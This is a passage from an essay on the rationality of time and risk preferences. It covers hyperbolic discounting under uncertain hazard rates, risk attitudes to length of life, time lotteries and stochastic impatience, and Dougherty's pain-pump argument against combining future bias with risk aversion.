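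The same reasoning applies to promises. Said (2018) points out in *Hyperbolic discounting* that a reward with a 60% chance of still being available after a delay should count for 60% of its present value.

This gives a constant discount rate only if the agent knows the hazard. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considered an agent that doesn't. Let the agent's beliefs about h follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that it thinks low hazards likelier than high ones. Its chance of surviving to t is then the average of e^(−ht) over all the hazards it considers possible:

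∫ (1/m)·e^(−h/m)·e^(−ht) dh = 1/(1 + mt), for h from 0 to infinity.

This is the hyperbolic discount function, which psychologists had fitted to the choices of people and animals. It falls quickly at first and then much more slowly than an exponential function.

| Years ahead | Weight with a known hazard of 5% | Weight with an unknown hazard averaging 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.17 |
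| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.02 |

The agent still gives weight to the distant future because it will reach that future only if the hazard turns out to be low, and a low hazard makes further survival likely.

Sozou's agent discounts hyperbolically but need not reverse its plans, which is the problem that often leads economists to treat hyperbolic discounting as a mistake. Suppose the agent's average estimate of the hazard, m, is 20%, and it can have a prize of 100 now or 115 in a year. The later prize is worth 115/1.2, or about 96, so the agent takes 100 now. If the same choice is between years 10 and 11, the agent plans to wait, because 115/3.2 is more than 100/3. By year 10, having survived, the agent has lowered its average estimate of the hazard from 20% to 6.7%. The later prize is now worth about 108, so the agent waits as planned. Someone who takes the 100 in year 10 either hasn't learned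 from having survived or has met a new danger.

Sozou assumed that the agent is risk-neutral. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extend the explanation to other risk attitudes and find that a subject who discounts exponentially but doubts that payments will arrive can look like a hyperbolic discounter. More risk-tolerant subjects typically look more hyperbolic and more biased towards the present, so an experimenter who ignored risk attitudes could mistake a difference in risk tolerance for a difference in impatience.

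An unknown hazard can also make an agent's average lifespan infinite. With a known hazard of 5% a year, the agent lives for 20 years on average. If the hazard is unknown, with a mean of 5%, the agent still has an even chance of being gone within 20 years. But its chance of surviving to year t, 1/(1 + mt), falls so slowly that the chances for all future years add up to an infinite average lifespan. An agent that values every year equally would therefore put an infinite value on its future, even if it isn't risk-seeking.

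### Attitude to the length of life

An agent that values each year of life equally, and averages over the lives it might have, is risk-neutral about how long it lives. It is indifferent between 50 years for certain and a coin flip between 20 years and 80. *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* (Bommier, 2006) shows that the usual economic treatment of uncertain survival amounts to this strong assumption. Without it, time discounting depends directly on a person's preferences about length of life. An earlier paper, *Aversion for early death and the structure of time preference* (Bommier, 2001), argues that a person who is risk-averse about length of life should discount future consumption by more than the chance of not surviving to enjoy it.

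A simple case shows how this works. Suppose each year brings one unit of utility, the hazard is a constant h, and the agent has no pure time preference. It values a life of T years at −e^(−kT), where k is positive, so it is risk-averse about length of life. Now offer it a small extra benefit at date t. The agent receives the benefit only if it lives past t, and one more unit of utility adds k·e^(−kT) to the value of a life of length T. Since the probability density of dying at T is h·e^(−hT), the benefit is worth, per unit,

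∫ k·e^(−kT)·h·e^(−hT) dT = [hk/(h + k)]·e^(−(h+k)t), for T from t to infinity.

The part in square brackets is the same for every date, so the agent discounts at the rate h + k. The agent is not impatient in the ordinary sense, but late benefits come only in lives that are already long, and it cares less about improving those.

A risk-seeker cares more about improving them. If it values a life of T years at e^(aT), where a is positive, the same calculation gives a discount rate of h − a when a is less than h. If a is at least h, the integral is infinite.

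In the table, the hazard is 1% a year, so the average lifespan is 100 years. The last column shows the certain lifespan that the agent finds as good as its uncertain one.

| Attitude to length of life | Discount rate | Weight on a benefit in 50 years | Certain lifespan of equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse, k = 2% | 3% | 0.22 | 55 years |
| Risk-neutral | 1% | 0.61 | 100 years |
| Risk-seeking, a = 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.78 | 139 years |
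| Risk-seeking, a = 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | 256 years |
| Risk-seeking, a = 1% | Undefined | Undefined | None is long enough |

Risk-seeking over lifespan therefore makes an agent more patient. Someone who watched the extremely risk-seeking agent with a = 0.9% divide small benefits between dates would think it valued the future very highly, and could not distinguish it from a risk-neutral agent with a hazard of only 0.1%.

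The last row of the table shows a limit on how risk-seeking the agent can be about its lifespan while its values stay finite. At a = 0.5% its expected value is h/(h − a) = 2, but at a = 1% it is infinite, and the agent can no longer rank its options sensibly, as in the St Petersburg game. The limit tightens as the agent becomes safer from ending. If some improvement cut its hazard from 1% to 0.4%, the agent with a = 0.5% would go from finite values to infinite ones without any change in its tastes.

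This comes close to the kind of joint constraint that would make some pairs of attitudes irrational, but it has several gaps. Any constant pure time preference removes it, because lifetime utility then has a ceiling. The limit also depends on the exponential curve. An agent that values a life of T years at T² is risk-seeking too, and its expected value is 2/h², which is finite at every positive hazard. (Its attitude to further risk changes as it ages, however, whereas the exponential agent's does not.)

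A maximum lifespan also keeps the value finite, but it can make much of that value depend on a very small chance of reaching the maximum. If the hazard is 1%, a is 2%, and no life can last longer than 10,000 years, about half of the agent's expected value comes from its chance of living the full 10,000 years, which is less than 1 in 10⁴³.

Uncertainty about the hazard makes the limit stricter. The exponential agent's value is infinite if the agent gives any positive probability to the hazard being below a. Sozou's distribution always gives this a positive probability, however small a is. An exponential risk-seeker without pure time preference can therefore keep its values finite only if it is certain that its hazard is above a.

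Economists can't easily tell whether real people discount because they are impatient or because they are cautious about length of life. Bommier (2007) compares the standard model with one that has no time preference but allows aversion to risk over the whole life. For a given pattern of mortality, the second model can reproduce every prediction of the first, but their predictions differ when mortality changes. If two people learned exactly when they would die, the impatient one would still discount future years, while the one who discounted only out of caution would stop because the length of life would no longer be uncertain.

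Some evidence supports the cautious model as a description of people. In the 2001 paper, Bommier's simulations with realistic mortality patterns produced discounting close to hyperbolic. Bommier and Villeneuve (2004), in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, found that a model with risk aversion over length of life fitted the available data better than the standard one. But this evidence doesn't show that it is irrational to be risk-seeking about length of life.

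### Not knowing when a prize will arrive

An agent may be sure to be there to receive a prize but not know when it will come. In a time lottery, the prize is fixed but its date is random. For example, a prize might arrive either immediately or in 20 years, with equal probability. The average wait is 10 years, the same as for a prize that arrives in exactly 10 years. If the prize is worth one unit of utility, discounted expected utility gives the gamble a value of ½(1 + δ²⁰) and the certain date a value of δ¹⁰. The gamble is worth more for every δ between 0 and 1.

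At δ = 0.9 the gamble is as good as a certain delivery after about 5.5 years. Because δ^t falls steeply at first and then flattens out, the agent gains more from getting the prize ten years earlier than it loses from getting it ten years later. The utility function u doesn't affect this comparison, since the prize is the same in every case. The standard theory therefore implies that even someone who refuses every fair bet on money likes gambling on delivery dates.

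This liking fades as the agent becomes more patient. At δ = 0.99 the gamble is worth as much as a certain delivery after about 9.5 years, and at δ = 0.999 after about 9.95. A perfectly patient agent doesn't care about dates, so it is indifferent to risks about them. Discounted expected utility links risk-seeking over dates with impatience, the reverse of the pair that seemed most suspicious.

According to *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (2022), Chesson and Viscusi first noticed this in 2003, and Onay and Öncüler extended it in 2007 to every discount function with the same flattening shape. Switching to an unusual discount function helps only a little. DeJarnette, Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva prove in their *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020) that a decreasing discount function can't produce aversion to timing risk at every date.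 It would have to fall by at least as much each year as the year before, so it would eventually drop below zero.

They also claim that such an agent can be averse to small timing risks at only finitely many dates, which is too strong. If the yearly falls are 0.1, 0.2, 0.025, 0.05 and so on, with each pair a quarter the size of the one before, the agent is averse at every second date forever. Their proof does show that the aversion must shrink towards zero.

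People mostly don't share this liking for timing risk. *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020), by the same four economists, reports a laboratory experiment with real consequences, run in a short and a long version, and another that involved real effort. Almost all subjects violated the requirement to be risk-seeking over time lotteries. A single choice of the certain date is enough to violate it, so this doesn't mean that almost everyone was always averse to timing risk. The economists later summarised the result by saying that most people are not risk-seeking over dates.

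An agent can be averse to timing risk and still be consistent over time. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, consider an agent that prefers larger prizes and earlier dates. They also require stationarity, which means that adding the same independent delay to two options, even a random delay, never reverses the agent's preference between them. They argue that stationarity captures consistency over time together with indifference to the calendar date. With a continuity condition, these requirements imply that the agent values a prize x at a random time T at

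u(x)·e^(−rΦ(T)),

where r is its discount rate for certain dates and Φ(T) is the certain date that it finds as good as T. They prove that Φ must be a weighted average of the statistics

K_a(T) = (1/a)·log E[e^(aT)].

Each K_a summarises a random date by a single number, which is the ordinary mean when a = 0, earlier than the mean when a is negative, and later when a is positive. Discounted expected utility is the special case that puts all the weight on a = −r. If an agent with r = 0.1 puts all the weight on a = +0.1 instead, it treats the coin flip between now and 20 years as a certain wait of 14.3 years, so it prefers a certain wait of 10 years.

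An agent can also mix the two, for example by putting half of the weight on a = 0.1 and half on a = −0.1. This agent treats a 90% chance of receiving a prize immediately and a 10% chance of receiving it in 100 years as equivalent to a certain wait of 39 years, although the average wait is only 10. If the probabilities are reversed, the equivalent certain wait is 61 years, although the average is 90. The agent dislikes a small chance of a long delay and likes a small chance of a quick delivery, as people seem to.

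In this model r and the weights in Φ are separate, so a patient agent can have any attitude to timing risk, but it no longer maximises expected utility. Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on why the agent discounts. Suppose δ is 0.9 only because the agent has a 10% chance of dying each year, and it doesn't care when in its life the prize comes. It then has a 56% chance of receiving the prize under the gamble and a 35% chance if the prize comes in exactly 10 years, so choosing the certain date would only lower its chance of getting the prize. Aversion to timing risk makes more sense for an agent that is sure to survive and wants to plan around the date.

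### Pairing the larger prize with the earlier date

Suppose one lottery pays either 100 today or 50 in a year, and another pays either 50 today or 100 in a year, with equal odds in each case. Only the first lottery pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. An agent satisfies stochastic impatience if it never prefers the second kind of lottery to the first.

DeJarnette and his co-authors proved that, in a very broad class of models, an agent that is averse to even one timing risk must violate stochastic impatience. The connection is easiest to see if the agent applies a risk curve φ to discounted utility and has nothing except the prize. A prize with utility U at date t then has the value φ(δ^t·U).

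If φ is the logarithm, this becomes log U + t·log δ. The date and the prize add separately, so it doesn't matter which prize goes with which date. The value also falls linearly with t, so the agent is indifferent to timing risk. The logarithm is therefore the boundary for both properties. If φ is more sharply curved than the logarithm, the agent dislikes timing risk and prefers the mismatched lottery.

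An agent with φ(v) = −1/v and δ = 0.9 prefers the certain 10-year wait to the coin flip between now and 20 years. It values the matched lottery at −½(1/100 + 1/45) = −0.0161 and the mismatched one at −½(1/50 + 1/90) = −0.0156, so it prefers the mismatched lottery. This is because the worst outcome is a prize that is both small and late, and only the matched lottery includes one.

A theorist who accepts that people dislike timing risk can give up either stochastic impatience or some other assumption. Selden's model, in which the agent evaluates each period's risk separately, keeps stochastic impatience because it drops expected utility across periods. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* instead proposes allowing some future bias, the opposite of the more familiar present bias.

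### Limits on caution and on risk-seeking

Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, apply the condition to streams of consumption. Their example is a choice between two lotteries over permanent raises in consumption. The matched lottery gives the agent an even chance of consuming 20% more from today or 10% more from next year. The mismatched lottery gives an even chance of 10% more from today or 20% more from next year.

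Under discounted expected utility, an agent satisfies stochastic impatience exactly when its discount function never increases, so every ordinary impatient agent satisfies it. An impatient agent can violate it when risk and time have separate parameters. For Epstein-Zin preferences, Dillenberger and his co-authors prove that stochastic impatience holds only if relative risk aversion lies between 1 and the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, or equals that inverse.

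Economists who use the model to explain stock prices almost always choose values outside this range. Bansal and Yaron's 2004 model, for example, has risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5, whose inverse is 0.67. With a discount factor of 0.998 per period, its agent prefers the mismatched raises. The one-period delay falls on the 10% raise in the matched lottery and on the 20% raise in the mismatched one. Delaying the 20% raise means losing about twice as much consumption. But with risk aversion of 10, the agent minds a small loss about (1.2/1.1)¹⁰ = 2.4 times as much when it has the smaller raise, so it prefers to delay the larger one.

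If the agent is less risk averse, the raises have to be larger or closer together in size before it makes this choice. With Barro's 2009 parameters, which include risk aversion of 4, raises of 35% and 40% are enough. Dillenberger and his co-authors know of no application of the Epstein-Zin model that satisfies stochastic impatience. Tallarini's 2000 version of the risk-sensitive model, in which φ is exponential, also violates it.

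When a general risk curve φ is applied to the discounted average of utility v, stochastic impatience holds if φ is no more concave than log(v − v_min) and no more convex than −log(v_max − v), where v_min and v_max are the lowest and highest utility possible in any period. In continuous time, these limits are also necessary. Stochastic impatience therefore limits how cautious or risk-seeking the agent can be, relative to its dislike of uneven consumption.

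Risk-seekers break the rule when they face losses. Take an agent with one unit of utility a year for ever and δ = 0.95, so that its future is worth 20 units in total, and let φ(U) = e^(0.1U). A coin toss decides when and how far its utility falls:

| What the coin decides between | Lifetime totals | Average total | Average of e^(0.1U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing everything now, or half from next year | 0 or 10.5 | 5.25 | 1.93 |
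| Losing half now, or everything from next year | 10 or 1 | 5.5 | 1.91 |

Stochastic impatience requires choosing the second lottery, which delays the larger loss. The risk-seeker chooses the first, accepting a chance of the larger loss immediately because that lottery's better outcome is slightly better than the second's. With φ(U) = e^(0.05U), it would choose the second.

For a risk-seeker with φ(U) = e^(aU) in continuous time, the general limit is that a can be at most ρ/R, where ρ is the discount rate and R is the difference between the best and worst utility per year. This means that a times R/ρ, the largest possible permanent loss of discounted lifetime utility, must not exceed 1. With R = 1, a can be at most 0.05 for an agent that discounts at 5% a year, and at most 0.001 for one that discounts at 0.1%. More patient agents can therefore be less risk-seeking under stochastic impatience.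 If utility per year has no upper limit, stochastic impatience allows no risk-seeking beyond what is already in u.

Replacing expected utility with a theory like Buchak's doesn't prevent violations of stochastic impatience. Dillenberger and his co-authors show that in continuous time, models that weight the better and worse results of a coin flip unequally also violate it. An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² gives three quarters of the weight to the worse result. At δ = 0.9, it values the matched lottery over prizes of 100 and 50 at 58.75 and the mismatched one at 60. When the prizes are losses, the risk-seeking agent with r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² prefers the lottery in which the larger loss would come sooner.

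### Is stochastic impatience a demand of reason?

The best argument for stochastic impatience splits each lottery over raises into a shared part and an extra part. Both lotteries give the agent at least a 10% raise, starting today or next year with equal probability. They differ only in whether an extra 10% comes with the earlier date or the later one. An agent that prefers benefits sooner should surely want the extra on the earlier date. People seem to agree. Dillenberger and his co-authors cite a 2020 experiment by Lanier, Miao, Quah and Zhong that found support for the condition.

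But an extra raise may be worth more to an agent that has been unlucky. The mismatched lottery gives the agent the raise when the coin toss has already made it wait. This is a kind of insurance, which a cautious agent can reasonably want even if it has to wait for the payment. Neither lottery is better than the other on both heads and tails, so the agent can choose the mismatched one without passing up a sure improvement. An agent that chooses it may also satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since the agent with φ(v) = −1/v maximises expected utility over whole lives.

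Stochastic impatience is also independent of monotonicity, which has a stronger claim to be a requirement of rationality. Dillenberger and his co-authors note that an Epstein-Zin agent can satisfy stochastic impatience and violate monotonicity, and that the exponential model always satisfies monotonicity but violates stochastic impatience if utility can vary enough. They don't insist that rational agents satisfy stochastic impatience. They also offer it as a simple test, since a person's answer to one question about the raises can reveal that her risk aversion differs a lot from the inverse of her elasticity of substitution. It seems best to regard stochastic impatience as a common and sensible taste that a rational agent can lack.

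Much of the condition places no restriction on an agent with no impatience. If a prize of 100 is worth the same today as in a year, the matched and mismatched lotteries both give an even chance of 100 or 50. The agent is indifferent between them whatever its attitude to risk, so every attitude satisfies the condition.

Permanent changes are different, because a change that starts later lasts for less time. For an agent with no discounting, a known lifespan of N years and φ(U) = e^(aU), the same calculation limits a to at most 1/(N × R). With R = 1, that is 0.01 for a life of a century and one millionth for a life of a million years. The limit is similar for an agent with an unknown end date, where a had to be below h, which is 1 divided by the average lifespan. In both cases, the limit on risk-seeking is lower when the agent's expected lifespan is longer. Exceeding the limit only gives an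 agent with a known lifespan unusual preferences about lotteries, but it makes expected value infinite for an agent with no maximum lifespan.

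## Can two attitudes that are each permissible be irrational together?

An agent that violates stochastic impatience may simply have unusual tastes. A pair of attitudes would be harder to defend if other people could lead anyone who held both, step by step, into a sure loss. Preferences about ice cream can lead to such a loss. A person may prefer chocolate to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, or vanilla to chocolate, and none of these preferences is a mistake on its own. If she has all three, a trader can charge her to exchange vanilla for strawberry, then exchange the strawberry for chocolate and the chocolate for vanilla. She ends up with the vanilla she started with and less money. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

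*On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* (Dougherty 2011) gives the clearest argument of this kind about risk and time. It concerns people who are risk-averse and would rather their pains were in the past.

### Future bias

Future bias is a preference for pains to be in the past and pleasures to be in the future. Derek Parfit's example is a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit expected most people in this position to hope they had the ten-hour operation, because then the pain would be over.

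Greene, Latham and colleagues (2021) tested preferences this lopsided in *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*, using stories about an astronaut's meals. Phillips (2021) reports in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* that people preferred ten unpleasant experiences in the past to one in the future, but that most did not prefer one favourite meal in the future to ten in the past. People may therefore be more future-biased about bad experiences than about good ones.

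Future bias concerns how an agent weighs the future against the past, whereas the discount factor δ describes how it weighs one future date against another. An agent that does not discount the future at all (δ = 1) may ignore its past completely, and an agent with δ = 0.5 may care about yesterday's pain as much as today's.

A future-biased person's preferences reverse as time passes. On Monday she would rather have a two-hour operation on Thursday than a four-hour operation on Tuesday. On Wednesday she would rather have had the four-hour one. Although nobody can move a pain into the past, Dougherty shows that this reversal can still affect her choices if she doesn't know what happened in her past.

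### The pain pump

Dougherty's patient is also risk-averse about pain. In any fifty-fifty gamble, she will accept at least a slight increase in her average pain to bring the good and bad outcomes closer together. On Monday she learns that she will have one of two courses of surgery, with equal probability. The early course is a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a one-hour operation on Thursday. The late course is a single three-hour operation on Thursday. Every operation is painful and causes several days of amnesia, so on Wednesday she won't know which course she is on.

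On Monday the hospital offers her a pill called Help Early. It shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthens it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday the hospital offers her Help Late, which lengthens Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shortens it by 30 minutes on the late one.

| Pills taken | Total pain (early course / late course) | Pain still to come on Wednesday (early course / late course) |
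|---|---|---|
| None | 5h 00m / 3h 00m | 1h 00m / 3h 00m |
| Help Early only | 4h 31m / 3h 31m | 0h 31m / 3h 31m |
| Help Late only | 5h 30m / 2h 30m | 1h 30m / 2h 30m |
| Both | 5h 01m / 3h 01m | 1h 01m / 3h 01m |

On Monday all the pain is in the future, so she compares the totals. Help Early narrows the gap between the courses from two hours to one but adds a minute to her average pain, which Dougherty assumes she will accept. By Wednesday she cares only about the pain still to come. Help Late narrows the gap in that remaining pain by an hour and leaves the average unchanged, so she takes it too. Taking both pills gives her one more minute of pain on Thursday, whichever course she is on, and no benefit.

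She would do this even if she knew about both offers from the start. On Monday, Help Early narrows the gap in total pain by an hour whether or not she will take Help Late. On Wednesday, Help Late narrows the gap in future pain by an hour whether or not she took Help Early. On both days she would rather take neither pill than both, but she can't choose between those two options on either day. Dougherty compares her Monday self and her Wednesday self to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma.

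With these operations, Help Late always narrows the gap even if she gives past pain some weight, as long as it is less than three eighths of the weight she gives future pain. A hospital could exploit a milder bias by using different operations.

### Why the two attitudes clash

Dougherty considers the view that only the combination is irrational, but worries that it is ad hoc, asking what is special about risk aversion and future bias. One answer, suggested by the table, is that the patient judges risk by total pain, and future bias changes which pain counts toward that total. Once Tuesday's four hours no longer count, the early course changes from the bad outcome to the good one, so the same choice that reduced risk on Monday increases it on Wednesday. An agent that applies a Kihlstrom-Mirman curve to its lifetime utility, but leaves out the years already lived, abandons its plans for the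 same reason.

A patient who maximised discounted expected utility, treating each day as a separate period, would not take both pills. On both Monday and Wednesday, she would judge Thursday's pain separately from Tuesday's. If she were risk-averse about each day's pain, she would refuse Help Early because it widens the gap on Thursday from two hours to three. Ignoring past pain would not harm her, since Tuesday's pain never affected her choices about Thursday.

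The pump also works on a future-biased patient who is risk-seeking about total pain, and so will accept slightly more pain on average for a wider spread of outcomes. The hospital reverses the pills. On Monday it offers one that adds 31 minutes to the early course and removes 29 from the late one. On Wednesday it offers one that removes 30 minutes from the early course and adds 30 to the late one. Each pill widens the gap she cares about when it is offered, and together they again add a minute to her pain. This is the closest the argument comes to the patient risk-seeker, but it relies on her future bias rather than her patience. If she counted past pains equally with future ones, she would refuse the second pill, however patient she was.

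### Which attitude is to blame?

Dougherty tentatively blames future bias. The patient endorses both her Monday and Wednesday preferences, and together they lead her to act against herself. Someone who moves from the political left to the right in middle age also changes her preferences, but she no longer endorses the old ones. Dougherty admits that the conclusion is hard to accept, because it requires a person to be indifferent between having root canal surgery in a minute and having just had it. But the only reasons he can find for preferring to have just had it, such as that the pain would be over, are circular.

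Others have looked for such a reason in the nature of time. Podgorski (2025) argues in *Rationality and Time Bias* that the main theories of time don't provide one. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future doesn't, it would make more sense to care about past pains than about future ones. Almost no one holds the reverse theory, that the future exists and the past doesn't. This weakens the case for future bias, though it matters less to followers of Hume, who think preferences don't need reasons.

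Greene and Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that anyone who thinks it irrational to prefer nearer pleasures should reject future bias too. One of their arguments combines future bias with a dislike of regret. Suppose Freddie and Annie must take turns chewing a bone. If Freddie goes first, he will later wish he had gone second, because his pleasure will be over while Annie's is still to come. If he goes second, he will never have this regret. So he may accept a smaller bone to go second, although he would enjoy the larger one more.

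Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, gives an argument that does not rely on regret or risk. Victoria counts five minutes of past pleasure as equal to one minute of future pleasure. She eats at a restaurant that asks guests to pay what the meal is worth to them. Before the meal, she values its 50 minutes of pleasure at $50. Afterwards she values them at $10, and pays that. She also plans to spend five unpleasant hours clearing rubbish from a riverbank. When she finishes, she counts those five hours as a sacrifice of only one, so she goes back to work.

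A future-biased person could avoid Victoria's odd behaviour by settling on a price in advance and paying it, while still wishing the meal were ahead of her. Dougherty replies that this would make her preferences intransitive. If she is indifferent between a dollar and a minute of pleasure, whether the minute is past or future, transitivity requires her to be indifferent between the past minute and the future one. This reply depends on her having a fixed exchange rate between money and pleasure, and a defender of future bias may deny that her preferences about the past must obey one. She can pay $50 because she thinks it is a fair price, whatever she now wishes about the timing of the meal.

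A critic could instead blame the risk aversion. Dougherty thinks this would be surprising, since it seems to make it irrational to buy fire insurance from a company that expects to profit. But people usually insure a house because losing it would leave them poor, and each dollar matters more to someone poor. In the hospital, every minute of pain hurts equally. An expected-utility maximiser who gives each minute the same disutility would refuse Help Early, because it raises her expected pain. To want the pill, she must either think that total pain gets worse at an increasing rate, even across days she can't remember, or weight outcomes unequally, as in Buchak's theory. Her risk aversion is therefore easier to doubt than that of someone insuring her home.

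Braddon-Mitchell, Latham, Miller and colleagues, in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?*, argue that if two attitudes are irrational together, it doesn't follow that either is at fault. To blame one of them, a critic needs a principle such as that two permissible attitudes are also permissible together unless we have a clear intuitive grasp of why they conflict. The exception is meant for intransitive preferences, since the money pump explains what is wrong with them. But the pain pump, which targets the combination of future bias and risk aversion, is about as easy to follow. If following such an argument counts as a clear grasp, the exception covers that combination too. If it doesn't, intransitive preferences are a counterexample to the principle. Either way, the critic can't infer that one of the two attitudes is at fault.

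This reply seems right, and it is stronger once we see how future bias changes the total that the patient's risk aversion applies to. We still have some reason to suspect future bias, because it conflicts with both caution and risk-seeking about total pain, and perhaps with aversion to regret. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues consider an argument like this and think it would have some force for someone who was undecided and accepted the principle. But an attitude that conflicts with several others isn't necessarily irrational for someone who has none of them.

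### What people do when offered the pills

Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues also asked 100 undergraduate philosophy students whether they would take the pills in a hypothetical version of the case. They analysed the answers of the 75 who passed all the comprehension questions. Of these, 69 preferred the late course at the start, as expected. The researchers had also predicted that most people would take each pill, but only about half said they would.

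| | Took the second pill | Refused the second pill |
|---|---|---|
| Took the first pill | 19 | 18 |
| Refused the first pill | 15 | 23 |

About a quarter of participants took both pills and so chose an extra minute of pain with no benefit. The researchers found no association between the two choices. If people had tended to avoid the combination, that would have been weak evidence that they sense something wrong with it. The two attitudes led to this loss about equally often. Of the 37 people who took the first pill, 19 also took the second, and of the 34 who took the second, 19 had taken the first.

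The researchers treated the second pill as a test of future bias, but it also tests risk aversion. A future-biased person who doesn't mind risk has no reason to take it. Some of the people who refused it may therefore have been future-biased, which would help explain why the measured rate of future bias was lower than the 60% to 85% found in most of the earlier studies the researchers cite. The 15 people who took only the second pill may have wanted to reduce their risk, but not if it meant a minute of pain.

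The experiment can't settle whether the pair is irrational. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues favour a view on which an attitude is bad to the extent that it tends to harm the people who have it, so it matters how often people combine the two. For Dougherty, it matters only that anyone who did combine them would be vulnerable to the pump.

### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

Someone who defends both attitudes can deny that the patient's extra minute shows a defect in them. If the patient could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill, she could reject both pills and lose nothing. Perhaps she is only unlucky that she can't, as Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne said of Eve. Dougherty points out that the same excuse would protect the person with circular tastes in ice cream, who could also avoid a loss by binding herself to refuse the last trade. Anyone who accepts the excuse gives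 up the usual money-pump argument for transitivity.

Another defence is that rationality governs only the preferences an agent has at one time. The ice cream preferences conflict at a single time, whereas the patient's conflict only across days. On this view, her Monday and Wednesday selves are like two people who fail to cooperate, and neither is irrational. Dougherty replies that an agent who lasts through time, and endorses what she wants on both days, should be able to act as one agent. This reply is more convincing the more one thinks of a person's past and future selves as the same agent.

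Phillips argues that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational, because nobody can properly compare the alternatives. Phillips thinks a preference is open to rational criticism only if the person could in principle represent both alternatives adequately. Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a fairly pleasant one in your future. To judge how good the past holiday would be, Phillips says, you have to imagine it from the inside, and so as present. But to have a future-biased preference, you must also represent it as past, since that is your reason for ranking it lower, and you can't coherently represent it as both present and past.

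The doubtful step is the assumption that a person uses a single act of imagination to weigh both how enjoyable an event would be and when it would happen. She can imagine a holiday to judge how enjoyable it would be and treat its date as a separate fact, much as she might imagine a meal and then look at the price. Even if Phillips is right about the preference, the patient who takes both pills has made choices that leave her worse off in every case, and those choices are open to criticism.

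### A patient risk-seeker who keeps to its plans

An agent that maximises discounted expected utility is safe from every finite version of these arguments, even if it is extremely patient and risk-seeking. It is time-consistent, so by choosing the best option at each step it carries out the plan it ranked highest at the start. If accepting a finite series of offers would leave the agent with less utility in every case than refusing them all, then refusing them all was a better plan from the start, and the agent would have followed that plan or a better one. This holds for any utility function u and any δ, provided that the expected utilities are finite.

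Such an agent can still accept a series of bets that will almost certainly lose it money, as the exponential risk-seeker does when it accepts a hundred coin tosses. This isn't a money pump, because the agent bets for the rare case in which it wins, and in that case betting leaves it better off.

### Discounting that changes with distance

The agent loses this protection if it discounts in some other way, as does the person who pays to swap her 2035 prize for a 2036 one and then pays to swap back. Podgorski's example is Subira, who gives immediate pleasures their full weight and discounts later ones sharply at first, but never below a fifth of their value. Suppose her weight on a pleasure t months away is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1^t. Today she values 5 units of pleasure in one month at 1.4, and 10 units in two months at 2.08. When the first month is nearly over, the values are about 5 and 2.8, so she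 too pays to exchange the smaller pleasure for the larger one and then pays to reverse the exchange. In 1955 Robert Strotz published the first proof that only exponential discounting avoids this problem, provided the agent applies the same pattern of discounting from each new date.

Foresight helps Subira in a way it couldn't help Dougherty's patient. If she knows she will reverse the first exchange, she has no reason to pay for it. But a trader can exploit her foresight too. If she already has the 10 units, she will pay him today not to offer her the 5 next month.

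This may not make Subira irrational now, before she has made any exchange, because she might discount differently by next month. Podgorski thinks the best version of the argument is that anyone who discounts the future in a certain way is committed to endorsing the same way of discounting later, and that it is irrational to endorse preferences that make one exploitable. But Podgorski finds it hard to say what endorsement means here. It can't be a desire to keep discounting in the same way, because someone who cares more about today than tomorrow, but equally about all later days, should want her future self to treat every day alike.

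Subira's trouble has nothing to do with risk. The amounts are already in units of utility, so she would make the same exchanges whether she was cautious or reckless about money. Giving the distant future more weight would not help her either, unless this also changed the shape of her discounting.

### Risk-weighted agents

An agent that follows Buchak's theory can reverse its plans even if it discounts exponentially. For example, the risk-seeker with linear utility and r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² values a coin flip for $100 at $75, so it prefers the flip to a sure $70. Suppose that an earlier coin flip decides whether the agent gets anything, and that all payments are due on the same day.

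| Ticket | On heads | On tails | Value before the first flip | Value after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A second flip for $100 | Nothing | $43.75 | $75 |
| B | $70 for certain | Nothing | $52.50 | $70 |

If the agent holds ticket A, it will pay $5 to exchange it for ticket B. If the first coin then lands heads, it will pay another $2 to exchange the $70 for the second flip, which leaves it with what ticket A would have given it, minus $7. If the first coin lands tails, the agent is $5 worse off than if it had kept ticket A. It therefore loses money either way, and the amounts don't depend on δ.

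As with Subira, an agent that foresees the second exchange will not pay for the first. But it then goes without a ticket it would rather have, and if it already held ticket B, it would pay the trader not to return with the second offer. An agent that can commit itself does better, because it pays $5 for ticket B and keeps the $70 when the coin lands heads. But it must then refuse the second flip even though it would prefer to accept, so its risk function no longer describes what it does at each step.

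Thoma assumes this kind of resolute choice when she argues that risk-weighted agents become less cautious over a lifetime. Defenders of Buchak's theory who rely on resolute choice have a good answer to the charge that its agents can be exploited, but they have to explain why an agent should follow a plan it no longer prefers. An expected-utility maximiser with a convex utility function never faces this problem.

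### An endless series of bets

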